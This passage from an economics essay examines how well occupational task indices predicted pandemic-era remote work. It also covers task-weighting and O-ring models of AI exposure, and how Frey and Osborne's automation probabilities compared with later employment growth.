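Bick and colleagues did not ask about occupation, so they could test the index only through averages. For each industry, they compared the share of jobs that the index marks as teleworkable with the growth in fully home-based work. Averaged over the months of 2020, differences in the index accounted for 33.5 percent of the variation between industries and 82.8 percent of the variation between demographic groups, such as graduates and non-graduates. There were few demographic groups to fit, however, and graduates are so much more likely to hold both remote jobs and desk jobs that many crude measures of office work would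 probably have done well too. A business survey by Bartik and co-authors, which Bick and colleagues cite, found a similar relationship.

### Errors in both directions

Part of the first error, teleworkable jobs that nobody did at home, comes from the wording of the question. Someone who had worked at home for years was not doing so "because of the pandemic" and could correctly answer no. Many employers also made people come in. Bick and colleagues asked daily commuters in December 2020 why they still went in, and 22 percent said they could do some or all of the job from home but their employer required them to come in.

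Habits from before the pandemic mattered too. Among workers with teleworkable jobs, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found in the 2017–18 data that about 30 percent of managers and business and financial staff teleworked, compared with about 10 percent of office and administrative support workers. Dey and colleagues found that telework rose in both kinds of occupation during the pandemic, but the ones that had used it little before stayed well behind through the second half of 2020, even though everyone had the same reason to stay away. Jobs rated teleworkable from O*NET data therefore still had different telework rates depending on the occupation.

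The second error, people working at home in "impossible" jobs, was more common among workers with more education. In occupations that the revised rules class as unsuitable for telework, 35 percent of workers with advanced degrees teleworked between May and December, compared with 6 percent or less of those without a bachelor's degree. Some of these teleworkers probably did the paperwork or planning in a mostly physical occupation, which a single score for the whole occupation cannot capture. Others did the main part of their job in a new way. For example, the rule about weekly exposure to disease rules out telework for nearly all doctors, but some started seeing patients by video.

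Workers' own judgements of whether their jobs could be done from home were not much more reliable. In the December survey by Bick and colleagues, 418 people had commuted every day in February but by then worked from home at least one day a week. Nearly a quarter of them said that their February job could not be done from home. Some had changed jobs since, but 79 percent of the people who had switched from commuting every day to working from home were still in the same job.

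The index also predicted fairly well who would lose work, though it was not built to measure that. In May 2020, according to Dey and colleagues, 34 percent of workers in occupations unsuitable for telework had been unable to work at some point in the previous four weeks because their employer closed or lost business, compared with 19 percent in suitable ones. Langemeier and Tito found that working in a suitable occupation lowered the chance of unemployment by 1.4 percentage points more in March and April 2020 than in normal times, with other differences between workers held constant. The figure was 2.7 points for the rival index based on email and phones.

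Another finding by Bick and colleagues makes it doubtful that working from home saved these jobs. Of the people who already worked entirely from home in February, 14.7 percent had no job in May, almost the same as the 15.7 percent of daily commuters. People working from home could still lose their jobs if customers stopped buying. The index probably succeeded here partly because banks and software companies have many desk jobs and also kept their customers, while restaurants have few desk jobs and lost their customers.

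### What lasted

Dingel and Neiman described their 37 percent as an upper bound on the share of jobs that might feasibly be done from home, since their conditions leave out many things that make working from home difficult but not impossible. It would have been much too high as a forecast of how much remote work would last, because the share of workers fully at home had fallen to about a fifth by the end of 2020.

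Estimates of remote work after the pandemic restrictions ended differ because they measure different things. Davis (2024), in *Work from home, AI, and the labor market*, measures the share of full paid days that Americans worked at home. This share was 7.2 percent in 2019, more than half in the spring of 2020 and about 28 percent after the restrictions ended. Barrero and Bloom report that employees average about one day a week at home, according to businesses, which expect much the same in five years. Chinander (2026), in *Is remote work declining?*, finds that around 22 percent of employed people worked remotely over the last two years, and that the hours they worked at home fell slightly.

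The size of the lasting increase is somewhat disputed. Davis's series joins a government time-use survey for 2019 to newer surveys for the later years, so part of the increase could come from the change of survey. AEI's *Working from Home Has Increased More Modestly Than Many Believe* (2023) takes a more cautious view. Axios' *Remote work continues to thrive* (2026) uses the time-use survey throughout and reports that 24 percent of workers did some or all of their work at home in 2019 and 34 percent in 2022, with little change since. That is a rise of about two-fifths, compared with a fourfold rise in Davis's series. Both may be right, since an hour of answering email in the evening counts in Axios' measure but not in Davis's.

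On any of these measures, remote work settled well above its pre-pandemic level and well below its peak. The ranking of industries has held up better than the level of remote work. The index classified 76 percent of jobs in finance and insurance as teleworkable, compared with 4 percent in accommodation and food services. These two sectors had the highest and lowest telework rates in December 2024, at 61.5 and 3.8 percent, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *The geographic and economic implications of working from home*.

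A model by Bick and colleagues helps explain why a job can be feasible at home, move there, and then move back. A piece of work takes one day at the workplace and 1/*z* days at home, where *z* is the worker's productivity at home. Going in costs an extra χ, which covers the commute and any risk of infection. If the pay is the same either way, the worker prefers home when

$$\frac{1}{z} < 1 + \chi$$

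Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone needs 1.2 days to do at home what takes a day at the office, and that commuting is equivalent to another 0.1 days of work. This person normally goes in, because 1.2 is more than 1.1. If the virus adds the equivalent of 0.3 days to going in, the person works from home, then goes back when the virus recedes. Bick and colleagues call this kind of move substitution. The index classifies a job like this as teleworkable before, during and after the pandemic.

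A worker who needs only 1.05 days at home would have been better off there all along, but the employer didn't allow it. If the pandemic leads the employer to drop the rule, the worker can stay home for good. Bick and colleagues call this adoption, and they argue that it explains much of the shift to working from home. If the increased burden of going in had been the only cause, the occupations where it rose most should have had both the most moves home and the most lost jobs. In fact, groups that moved home more lost fewer jobs. This argument depends on the details of the model, so I give more weight to the direct evidence from the December survey, in which 64 percent of the 418 switchers said they had commuted every day in February mainly because their employer required it.

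Feasibility therefore limits adoption, but how far adoption falls below that limit depends on costs and rules that O*NET does not record. Workers' own expectations were a better guide to later adoption. In December 2020, 12.5 percent of workers surveyed by Bick and colleagues expected to work entirely from home in the future, and another 24.5 percent expected to do so part of the time. The total of 37 percent is close to the 34 percent in the time-use survey. The index also measures whether a job can be done *entirely* at home, while much of the remote work that lasted takes up only part of the week. Tito (2025), in *What Drives the Rise in Remote Work?*, cites an October 2024 survey in which employers planned about 2.3 remote days a week for workers able to work from home, roughly double the level of early 2020.

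### The limits of the experiment

Besides making commuting riskier, the virus led governments to close workplaces and tell people to stay at home. The strictest orders ran from late March through April, but the survey questions on telework began in May and so missed them. The share of days worked at home later rose and fell roughly with the orders, though Bick and colleagues warn that this does not show which caused which.

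Even strict closure orders generally exempted essential workplaces. An office worker at a hospital or a food distributor could have had a fully teleworkable job and still gone in every day, because the site was open and the employer wanted people there. That worker would appear in the household survey as working on site, so the index would seem to have misclassified the job.

Other jobs dropped out of the test because demand fell. Dey and colleagues estimate that 42 million people lost some work in the four weeks before the May survey because their employer had closed or lost business. These losses fell more heavily on occupations unsuited to telework, so the people left in the sample were not representative of the February workforce.

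Conditions at home were also unusual, because schools had closed and many people were working next to their children. By May, the share of people working entirely from home had risen by 25 percentage points among workers with children and 24 points among those without. By December, it was still 18 points above its February level among workers without children, but only 4 points above it among parents. An occupational score can't capture this difference because it is the same for everyone in an occupation.

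Jobs that people did from home, but badly, are the hardest to classify. In May and June 2020, 78 percent of schoolteachers teleworked, though only 38 percent did in the last quarter of the year. The original index classified teaching as teleworkable, so the May and June figure counts as a success for it. The revised rules classified teaching as unsuitable, so the same figure counts as a large error. Without teachers, the telework rate in unsuitable occupations would have been 8.9 percent in those months instead of 13.7. Dey and colleagues defend their classification by arguing that remote lessons teach children less, and they suggest reading the two categories as "favorable" and "not favorable" for telework. Medicine raises the same problem, since a doctor on a video call can discuss symptoms but cannot feel a swollen abdomen. People accepted a large loss of quality in the spring of 2020,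 and whether such jobs "can be done at home" depends on how much loss one accepts.

### Why AI has had no March 2020

Before the pandemic, remote work spread about as slowly as most new ways of working. Davis estimates that full days worked at home made up 0.6 percent of paid workdays in 1975, 2.2 percent in 1995 and 7.2 percent in 2019. The jump in 2020 required both a shock and tools that were already good enough and widely available, including home broadband, video calls and shared online files. If the same virus had arrived in 1995, a similar list of jobs that could feasibly be done from home would have matched who actually worked from home much less closely.

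No comparable shock has pushed employers to adopt AI. In March 2020 many employers had to choose between remote work and no work, so even a clumsy arrangement was worth trying. An employer considering AI compares it with people who already do the job, and can wait for a better product or learn from competitors' mistakes. Legal risk is another reason to wait. Davis gives the example of a faulty AI diagnosis, where it is unclear whether the doctor, the developer or the insurer would be liable. In July 2024, Davis expected AI to change workplaces over decades, as steam power and electricity had.

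Even if that forecast is badly wrong about the speed, AI scores would be no easier to test. When adoption is voluntary, the first employers to adopt are usually those with the most to gain, and they differ from the rest in many ways besides the tasks their staff do. The pandemic put pressure on employers to try remote work in the same month, whether they were enthusiastic or sceptical. There has been no month when nearly all employers had a strong reason to try AI, so if an occupation with a high AI score makes little use of it, the score may be wrong or the employers may be slow to adopt.

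## Counting tasks or counting whole jobs: the example of remote work

The sudden shift to remote work in March 2020 can test a headline figure only after someone has decided how to add up the ratings behind it. Suppose a town has three occupations with equal numbers of workers. Bookkeepers could do all of their tasks from home, laboratory managers half of theirs, and cooks none.

| Counting rule | Bookkeepers (100%) | Laboratory managers (50%) | Cooks (0%) | Result |
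|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole job: every task must qualify | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| Task share: count the fraction of tasks | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| At least half of the tasks must qualify | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% |

Every row uses the same ratings. The whole-job rule, the kind Dingel and Neiman used, gives the share of people who could leave the workplace for good. The task share is closer to the amount of work that could be done from home. The "at least half" rule counts the jobs that could change a lot, but its result is sensitive to small changes near the cutoff. If laboratory managers could do only 49 percent of their tasks at home, the result would drop from 67 to 33 percent, while the task share would hardly change.

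### A third of tasks, but fewer whole occupations

In 2025, Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, applied more than one of these counts to real occupations. He had the language model GPT-4o label every task in O*NET as remote or not, and checked a small random sample by hand. About 34 percent of tasks were labelled remote. But only 18 percent of occupations had all three of their most important tasks labelled remote, and 13 percent had all of their top five.

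If remote tasks were distributed at random across occupations, less than half of one percent of occupations would pass the top-five test (0.34 to the fifth power). Remote tasks evidently cluster in the same occupations. Still, most occupations with some remote work also include important work that someone must do on site.

The 34 percent is close to Dingel and Neiman's 37 percent only by coincidence. Their figure is a share of jobs, weighted by the number of workers, while Barnett's is a share of task descriptions. The 13 percent is a closer equivalent, though it counts each occupation once, however many people work in it. Barnett suggests that the gap between 13 and 37 percent comes from different standards. Dingel and Neiman wanted to know what people could do at home in a pandemic, when a lesson by video was acceptable, whereas Barnett wanted to know which tasks AI agents that operate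 a computer might soon take over.

Barnett's larger question was how much the economy would grow if AI did all the remote work. That depends on how well remote work can stand in for on-site work, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Barnett used a standard formula for total output *Y*:

$$Y = A\left[\alpha R^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) N^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

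Here *R* is the amount of remote work, *N* the amount of on-site work, α the initial share of remote work (0.34) and *A* the general level of technology. *R*, *N* and *A* all start at 1. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and even an unlimited supply of remote work can raise output only to 1/0.66, or about one and a half times its starting level, because the amount of on-site work stays the same. In Barnett's cautious scenario, about half of the displaced remote workers also move into on-site jobs, so the economy doubles. If σ is 10, a hundredfold increase in the supply of remote work makes the economy grow more than tenfold.

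Barnett used the pandemic to judge which value was more likely. If remote and on-site work were poor substitutes, US GDP should have collapsed when about a third of workers were sent home. Instead, it fell by about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that may have come from people who stopped working altogether. Fitting the formula to data since 2008 gave a σ of 12.9, which Barnett advises taking "with a huge grain of salt".

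The unit of analysis should probably be even larger. In 2020, accountants did the same work from home that they had done at the office. Nobody used extra accounting to replace nursing or bricklaying, which is the kind of substitution that σ measures in the formula. The tasks that moved were also the easiest to move, and government payments supported spending in the meantime. Barnett considers the possibility that people could have done a large share of office work remotely all along, and argues that the conclusion would be the same because AI could then take over even more. But in that case the pandemic provides almost no evidence about σ, and without σ we can't use the formula to determine whether the economy would double or grow tenfold.

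Barnett also used published estimates of how well skilled and unskilled workers substitute for each other. These mostly lie between 1 and 3, and may be closer to 4 after correcting for publication bias. They are a rough stand-in for how well remote and on-site work substitute for each other, since surgeons are skilled but work on site, and many call centre workers need no degree but can work from home.

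The scenario also treats remote tasks as the tasks that AI will be able to do. The two groups surely overlap, because remote tasks need only a computer and an internet connection. But Medicare's payment rules still keep AI from reading scans alone, even though radiologists can do that work from home. And welding robots took over factory work that nobody could have done from home. Labeling a task as remote doesn't measure how hard it is for a machine, or whether customers or regulators would accept a machine doing it.

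### From task lists to actual telework

Barnett's labels describe what people could do remotely, while Nestoriak and Oh (2025), in *What Makes Work from Home Work?*, linked the tasks in individual jobs to whether employers allowed telework. They used the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Occupational Requirements Survey, in which employers describe a job's tasks in their own words and state whether its workers may telework. They used a small language model to match 555,081 of these descriptions to the most similar tasks in O*NET, then grouped those tasks into 37 broad activities. In a sample they checked by hand, about 84 percent of the matches looked right.

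Between 2018 and 2022, employers permitted telework for 11.4 percent of workers. The figure is low partly because the survey leaves out temporary pandemic arrangements. In 229 of 438 occupations, fewer than one worker in 200 had permission to telework. Even in the occupations most suited to telework, the share was well below 100 percent, at 80 percent for web developers and 65 percent for software developers. It was 24 percent for customer service representatives.

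Nestoriak and Oh then estimated how each activity changed the chance that a job permitted telework, holding the other activities constant. They made one set of estimates across about 102,000 jobs of all kinds and another comparing only jobs in the same occupation. The table gives some of the results in percentage points.

| Activity in the job | Across all jobs | Within the same occupation |
|---|---|---|
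| Analysing data | +8.7 | −0.5 |
| Interacting with computers | +8.0 | −0.3 |
| General physical activity | −7.2 | −0.4 |
| Coaching and developing others | −8.4 | −1.1 |
| Assisting and caring for others | −6.8 | −1.4 |

Across all jobs, 28 of the 37 activities had a statistically significant link with telework, nearly all in the expected direction. Within occupations, only four did, and "assisting and caring for others" is the only one of those four in the table. Task lists are therefore good at distinguishing between occupations, such as programmers and plumbers, but help little in predicting which programmers can work from home.

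Limits of the data may partly explain this. Employers describing a job from memory will leave tasks out, some matches are wrong, and jobs in the same occupation have similar lists. When Nestoriak and Oh looked only at customer service representatives, they did find a sensible pattern, in which telework was less common in jobs that involved communicating with colleagues or assisting others. Their results for software developers point the same way but deserve less weight, because they rest on only 500 jobs and the same regression links operating vehicles with an 85-point *higher* chance of telework.

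### Different jobs under the same title

Workers' own reports vary even more. Adams-Prassl, Boneva and colleagues (2021), in *Work that can be done from home*, asked 24,924 people in the United States and Britain between March and May 2020 what percentage of their tasks they could do from home. The average was about 40 percent in both countries, and most people said they could do some but not all of their tasks from home. Occupation and industry together accounted for only about a quarter of the variation between workers.

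Two occupational groups can have almost the same average but differ widely in how remote work is spread among their members. People in architecture and engineering could do 55 percent of their tasks from home on average, and people in office and administrative support could do 54 percent. Most of the engineers could do some of their tasks at home. Only 4 percent could do none and 6 percent could do all of them. Among the office staff, 16 percent could do none, 16 percent could do all, and many of the rest were close to none or all. If both groups had to leave the workplace, nearly every engineer could keep doing at least part of the job, while many office workers would carry on almost as normal and many others would stop.

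Some of this variation must be noise, since people interpret such a question differently. Adams-Prassl and colleagues reply that the occupational averages in the two countries had a correlation of 0.96. But averaging over hundreds of people removes the noise in individual answers, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it seems that those answers are reliable. The answers also predicted who lost work in the pandemic, even after the researchers controlled for occupation and industry, which is better evidence. Well-known estimates of the share of US jobs at high risk of automation range from 9 to 47 percent, partly because only some of them allow for differences between jobs with the same title.

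In the same survey, the share of tasks that people could do from home was more closely related to the hours they actually worked at home once the pandemic put pressure on them to do so. Across combinations of occupation and industry in the United States, the correlation was 0.46 before the pandemic and 0.86 in May 2020. Before the pandemic, hours worked at home depended much more on other things.

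Employers are a large part of those other factors. Hansen, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space*, trained a language model to read nearly 600 million job advertisements from five countries and mark those that offered at least one remote day a week. In 2022 the aerospace companies Boeing and Lockheed Martin each offered remote work in about half of their advertisements for managers. By 2025 Lockheed Martin offered it in nearly all of them and Boeing in about 10 percent. Managers' duties may well differ between the two companies, but they can hardly have changed enough in three years to explain this divergence.

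These companies are not unusual. Among 31,636 US employers, differences between broad industries accounted for only 9 percent of the variation in how often they advertised remote work. Hansen and colleagues also compared employers and occupations, and found that the employer alone explained 69 percent of the variation in remote offers, while the occupation alone explained 24 percent. Some of the differences may come from how companies write advertisements, since an advertisement can omit a remote option that the employer allows. Still, Hansen and colleagues have good grounds to conclude that in many occupations remote work is a choice about how to design jobs and run an organisation, rather than a purely technical matter.

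They also compared their results with Dingel and Neiman's classification. In 2025, the share of advertisements offering remote work averaged 16 percent in occupations classed as suitable for home working and 4 percent in the others. But the share ranged from 0.05 to 59 percent in the first group and from 0 to 38 percent in the second. A score for a whole occupation can at best be accurate for the average employer.

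### How much time does each task take?

AI exposure scores also depend on how the researcher adds up tasks, and here the weights matter as much as the counting rule. Barnett's 34 percent gives every task statement the same weight, although a task may fill most of the day or come up once a year. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, set out what a proper weight would be. If workers in occupation *k* do task *i* μ times a year and it takes *d* hours each time, its share of their working time is

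$$\pi_{k,i} = \frac{\mu_{k,i}\, d_{k,i}}{\sum_j \mu_{k,j}\, d_{k,j}}$$

O*NET asks workers how often they do each task. Bouquet and Sheffi convert the answer categories into yearly counts, such as 260 for "daily" and 2,080 for "hourly or more". By this method, the three largest tasks account for about 31 percent of the work in an average occupation. If tasks were weighted equally, any three would account for only 16 percent of the work in the median occupation, which has 19 tasks.

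But O*NET has no data on how long tasks take, so Bouquet and Sheffi assume that every task takes the same time. An analyst might answer messages every hour and write one report a day. Counted by frequency, the report makes up 260 of 2,340 task occurrences a year, or 11 percent of the job. If a message takes two minutes and a report three hours, the report takes up 92 percent of the time. An AI tool that only answers messages would then seem to cover about eleven times as much of the job as it does.

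Bouquet and Sheffi tested their assumption by supposing that non-routine tasks take longer than routine ones. When non-routine tasks took twice as long, the original weights explained 86 percent of the variation in the new weights, but when they took five times as long, the original weights explained only 56 percent. Bouquet and Sheffi consider it unlikely that task durations differ by more than ten to one, but the message and the report, both ordinary tasks, differ by ninety to one.

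Weighting tasks by pay instead of time also changes the totals. A language model built into other software could speed up some tasks by at least half. These tasks make up 42 percent of labour time but just over half of the wage bill, because better-paid people do more of them.

### Tasks that depend on one another

Even perfect time weights would leave a problem, because a weighted average treats tasks as separate. In many jobs they aren't. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat. Economists call this kind of work O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Michael Kremer introduced the idea in 1993, and Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply it to machines that take over some of a worker's tasks. In their model the value of the output is the product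 of the quality *q* of each task:

$$Y = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

The worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among the tasks that machines don't do. In a made-up example, a job has four tasks and an eight-hour day, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the four qualities multiplied together. Dividing the day evenly gives an output of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16. If a machine takes over two of the tasks at quality 2, the same quality the worker achieved, the worker can spend four hours on each of the other two, and output rises to 2 × 2 × 4 × 4, or 64.

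In this example, the worker's remaining tasks have become more valuable. Yet the job's exposure score would be 50 percent, which a reader could easily take to mean that the employer needs half as much of the worker's labor. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that scores based on simple averages overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way.

The example also shows why judging tasks one at a time is risky. If the machine's quality is 1, using it for one task raises output from 16 to about 19, since the worker has more time for the other three. Using it for a second task as well brings output back down to 16. The machine is equally good at both tasks, but the time saved on the first has made the worker better at the second.

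These numbers are too favorable to the worker because they assume that quality rises in proportion to time without limit. A lawyer with twice as long to think about a case doesn't give advice that is twice as good. The model is also a theory, and we don't know whether most jobs resemble it. A data entry clerk's tasks, for example, may be nearly independent of each other, in which case a simple average would be a fair summary.

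Better output doesn't guarantee more jobs either. In the 2026 essay *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans imagines that AI has automated 90 percent of lawyers' work. If cheaper and better advice attracts enough new clients, the remaining 10 percent could fill every lawyer's day. If it doesn't, law firms will need fewer lawyers. Employers can also change which tasks a job includes. A hospital that uses AI to read scans might have its radiologists both consult with physicians and oversee the AI, or it might give the oversight to a separate specialist.

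### The same average, spread differently

*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how the spread of exposure across a job's tasks affects employment. It contrasts a customer service chatbot, which affects nearly everything an agent does, with a system that files expense reports, which affects one small part of many jobs. Even a mediocre chatbot reduces the need for agents, while the expense system frees people to do other work.

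Suppose AI could do half of every task in one occupation, and in another could do half of the tasks completely and the rest not at all. Both occupations have an average exposure of 50 percent, but only workers in the second can shift their time to tasks with no exposure. Hampole and colleagues therefore measure both the average exposure of an occupation's tasks and its dispersion, or how unevenly exposure is spread across them.

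They used online résumés and job advertisements to find out what companies used AI for between 2010 and 2023, and compared the descriptions of those uses with those of O*NET tasks. Growing companies tend to adopt more AI, which could make AI appear to increase employment. To correct for this, they predicted each company's AI use from the growth of AI staff at the other companies it usually hires from. A one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure reduced an occupation's share of employment within the company by about 14 percent. The same increase in dispersion, with the average held constant, raised that share by about 8 percent.

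An occupation that moves up by one standard deviation on both would thus lose roughly 6 percent, less than half the loss its average exposure alone would suggest. Companies that used AI also grew faster, which offset much of the remaining loss, and Hampole and colleagues find little overall effect on employment.

The estimates are a limited guide to the present because they end in 2023 and so mostly cover earlier kinds of AI. They also rest on the assumption that an AI application replaces labour in a task if the two are described in similar words. They don't confirm the O-ring model either, because workers could benefit from switching tasks even if the qualities of those tasks didn't multiply. But they show that two occupations with the same average score can have measurably different outcomes, and the usual exposure indices report only the average.

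### Where remote work stops being a guide

A single on-site task can require a worker to come in for the day, so a whole-job rule is reasonable for fully remote work. When a job is partly remote, employers can schedule the on-site tasks on certain days of the week.

A task that AI can't do protects a worker much less. Suppose ten clerks each spend half their time on work that AI can take over. Under a whole-job rule, no jobs count as at risk, because every clerk still has something to do. But the employer could give the remaining work to five of them and dismiss the others. A task-share measure gives 50 percent, which matches the job losses in that case, but it would also give 50 percent if the employer kept all ten and used the spare time to serve more customers.

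Moving a task to someone's home leaves the same hours of work to do. The shift to remote work in 2020 therefore offers no evidence on how many people an employer needs once AI does half of a job.

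## Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities and later employment

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) contains the best-known estimate of how many jobs machines could take over. The estimate is a whole-job measure. It put 47 percent of US employment in occupations at high risk of "computerisation", meaning that computer-controlled equipment could do everything the occupation involves. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, found more than 4,100 citations of the paper by August 2019, along with studies that had applied its scores to countries including Germany, Japan and South Africa.

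### From 70 labels to 702 probabilities

Frey and Osborne wanted to rely less on one person's judgement than Blinder had in his offshorability index. With a group of machine learning researchers, they read the O*NET task lists of the 70 occupations they felt most confident about. They labelled an occupation automatable only if they thought state-of-the-art equipment could do every task, assuming enough data was available. They labelled 37 occupations automatable, including accountants, cashiers, taxi drivers and dishwashers, and 33 not automatable, including physicians, plumbers, waiters and economists.

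Frey and Osborne then picked nine O*NET variables to represent three things that were hard for machines. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts stood for creative intelligence. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others stood for social intelligence.

A statistical classifier learned how the nine variables went together with the 70 labels. It gives each occupation a hidden score *f*, which is similar for occupations with similar O*NET ratings, and converts the score into a probability:

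$$P(\text{automatable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}}$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88. An occupation unlike any of the 70 labelled occupations ends up near 0.5, so a probability in that range may only mean that the classifier had no similar occupations to learn from.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labels and having it predict the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. Given one occupation labeled automatable and one labeled not automatable, it gave the first a higher probability about 89 percent of the time. That is a good result, but it only shows that the experts' labels were consistent with the nine variables. If the experts were wrong about accountants, the classifier would have repeated their mistake for similar occupations.

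Frey and Osborne's classifier estimated the probability of automation for 702 occupations, which had 138 million jobs in 2010. It put 47 percent of this employment at high risk (a probability of 0.7 or more), 19 percent at medium risk, and 33 percent at low risk (below 0.3). The high-risk group included most transport, office support and factory workers and many service workers, and it was concentrated among people with low pay and little education.

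The 47 percent figure depends heavily on the probability cut-off for counting a job as at high risk. Using the same probabilities, Coelli and Borland put 64 percent of jobs at high risk with a cut-off of 0.5 and 31 percent with a cut-off of 0.9.

Frey and Osborne were more careful about timing in some places than in others. They described the high-risk jobs as potentially automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". They also wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and said they had left out wages, regulation and public resistance, among other factors. But they also suggested that readers could treat the probabilities as "a rough timeline", with the highest-rated occupations being automated "relatively soon".

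### Trouble with the labels

The whole method depends on the 70 labels, and Coelli and Borland found several of them hard to defend. The experts judged that machines could do all the work of accountants and auditors, even though O*NET's task list for them includes interviewing workers, conferring with company officials and designing accounting systems. The experts also judged jobs on the assumption that data would be available, which left out the work of gathering it. Twelve of the thirteen professional and technical occupations labelled automatable have average or higher O*NET ratings for gathering information.

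If dexterity is hard for machines, as the theory behind the scores assumes, occupations that need a lot of it should have lower automation probabilities. Across the full list, they have higher ones. Coelli and Borland tried simpler statistical models and still did not find the clear negative relationship that the theory implies, so they suspect the experts' labels are the problem. The experts had labelled sewing machine operators and electronic equipment assemblers as automatable, although both work with their hands all day.

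Coelli and Borland also doubt Frey and Osborne's claim that automation would come in two waves with a plateau between them. Frey and Osborne based this claim on how few occupations had middling probabilities of automation. But a model of this type, trained on a roughly even split of yes and no labels, tends to push its predictions towards 0 and 1 anyway.

### How 47 percent became 9 percent

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) wrote the most influential reply, *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries*. They objected that Frey and Osborne treated whole occupations as automatable, although even high-risk occupations often contain many tasks that machines do badly. They used an international survey of adult skills, in which workers report their tasks, to estimate how Frey and Osborne's probabilities varied with those tasks. They then used that relationship to predict a separate probability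 for each worker. In a 2017 version of the work, they estimated that only 9 percent of US jobs were at high risk.

The OECD later published estimates by Nedelkoska and Quintini based on the same survey. Hyee, writing for the OECD, explains that they treated an occupation as a bundle of tasks, some of which remain hard to automate. They estimated that 14 percent of jobs were at high risk of automation on average across countries, and 10 percent in the United States.

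Coelli and Borland think the 9 percent estimate is lower mostly because of the survey data behind it, not because it was based on tasks instead of job titles. The survey sorts workers into only 39 broad occupational groups and covers a limited set of tasks, so it hides large differences between occupations that Frey and Osborne had treated separately.

Blurring occupations together can change the share of workers at "high risk" without changing the average risk. Suppose a broad group contains two occupations of equal size, with automation probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. If the occupations are counted separately, half of the workers are above the 0.7 line for high risk. If the survey data don't distinguish the two occupations, every worker gets a prediction of about 0.5, and the share at high risk falls to zero.

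The OECD's estimates also depend heavily on the cut-off. Nedelkoska and Quintini put 14 percent of jobs above 0.7 and another 32 percent between 0.5 and 0.7. With a cut-off of 0.5, their share would be 46 percent, against 64 percent for Frey and Osborne's scores. The comparison is loose because the studies cover different countries, but lowering the cut-off removes a good part of the gap between them. Neither 9 nor 14 percent is therefore strong evidence that most jobs are safe. The weakest part of the original study also carried over into at least one later study, since Arntz and colleagues fitted their model to Frey and Osborne's own probabilities.

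### What happened to the jobs

Georgieff and Milanez checked the OECD's estimates against employment in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) summarises the results. Employment in the riskier half of occupations grew 6 percent on average, compared with 18 percent in the other half. Workers' average time in the same job, adjusted for their age, also fell more in the riskier occupations.

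The OECD calls its estimates good predictors of employment growth. That is a fair description of the averages, but the riskier half of occupations differs from the other half in many ways besides exposure to machines. In 2012 it employed 74 percent of workers with little education and 13 percent of the highly educated, so ranking occupations by schooling might have predicted growth nearly as well. The largest error was for food preparation assistants, who had the highest estimated risk of any occupation, at 50 percent. Their employment grew faster than that of any other group except information technology professionals.

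The estimates did not predict differences in employment growth between countries. The share of jobs at high risk ranged from 6.5 percent in Norway to 34.6 percent in Slovakia, yet employment grew faster in Slovakia. Countries with more jobs at high risk also had somewhat faster productivity growth, which may have supported employment by making goods cheaper. But poorer countries often catch up with richer ones for other reasons, so this is only weak evidence that automation caused the faster productivity growth.

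Coelli and Borland tested Frey and Osborne's own probabilities, using US data on 701 occupations from 2013 to 2018. They examined whether occupations with higher probabilities had grown more slowly, not whether 47 percent of jobs had gone, which would have been an unfair test. Occupations with higher probabilities did grow modestly more slowly. An occupation with a probability of 1 grew by about 6 percent over the five years, and one with a probability of 0 by about 13 percent. But the probabilities accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth between occupations, and 1 percent when Coelli and Borland measured growth from 2010, the year of the data used to produce the probabilities.

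Frey and Osborne's probabilities added little to an older way of classifying jobs. Since 2003, economists have sorted jobs into four categories by whether their tasks are routine and whether they are mainly mental or manual. Those categories accounted for 8.2 percent of the variation in employment growth, and adding Frey and Osborne's probabilities raised this to 8.4 percent. Routine office and sales jobs grew by about 1 percent, while each of the other three categories grew by 11 or 12 percent. Up to 2018, the probabilities predicted growth mainly because they picked out the same routine office jobs, although Frey and Osborne had argued that the old categories were no longer adequate because machine learning was moving beyond routine work.

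One result fit Frey and Osborne's theory. Employment grew more slowly in jobs that need little dexterity than in jobs that need a moderate amount, as one would expect if dexterity protects workers from automation. However, their scores gave the low-dexterity jobs a lower probability of automation than the moderate-dexterity ones.

Frey and Osborne's largest miss for a single occupation was probably personal care aides. They rated the job at high risk of automation, but the number of aides rose from 1.14 million in 2013 to more than 2 million in 2018. This must be partly because an ageing population needs more care.

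In 2022, Michael Handel of the Bureau of Labor Statistics examined 27 occupations that well-known books and papers had cited as examples of jobs under threat. Total employment in these occupations grew by 7.5 percent from 2008 to 2018, slightly more than the 6.6 percent growth in all US employment. The table shows the percentage growth for some that Frey and Osborne had also rated or labelled.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne | Growth, 1999–2009 | Official projection, 2008–18 | Actual growth, 2008–18 |
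|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | High risk | −36.6 | −11.1 | −50.9 |
| Loan officers | Labelled automatable | 49.0 | 10.1 | −3.5 |
| Counter and rental clerks | High risk | 6.2 | 3.1 | −2.7 |
| Forklift and industrial truck operators | Labelled automatable | −3.8 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Cashiers | High risk | 8.8 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
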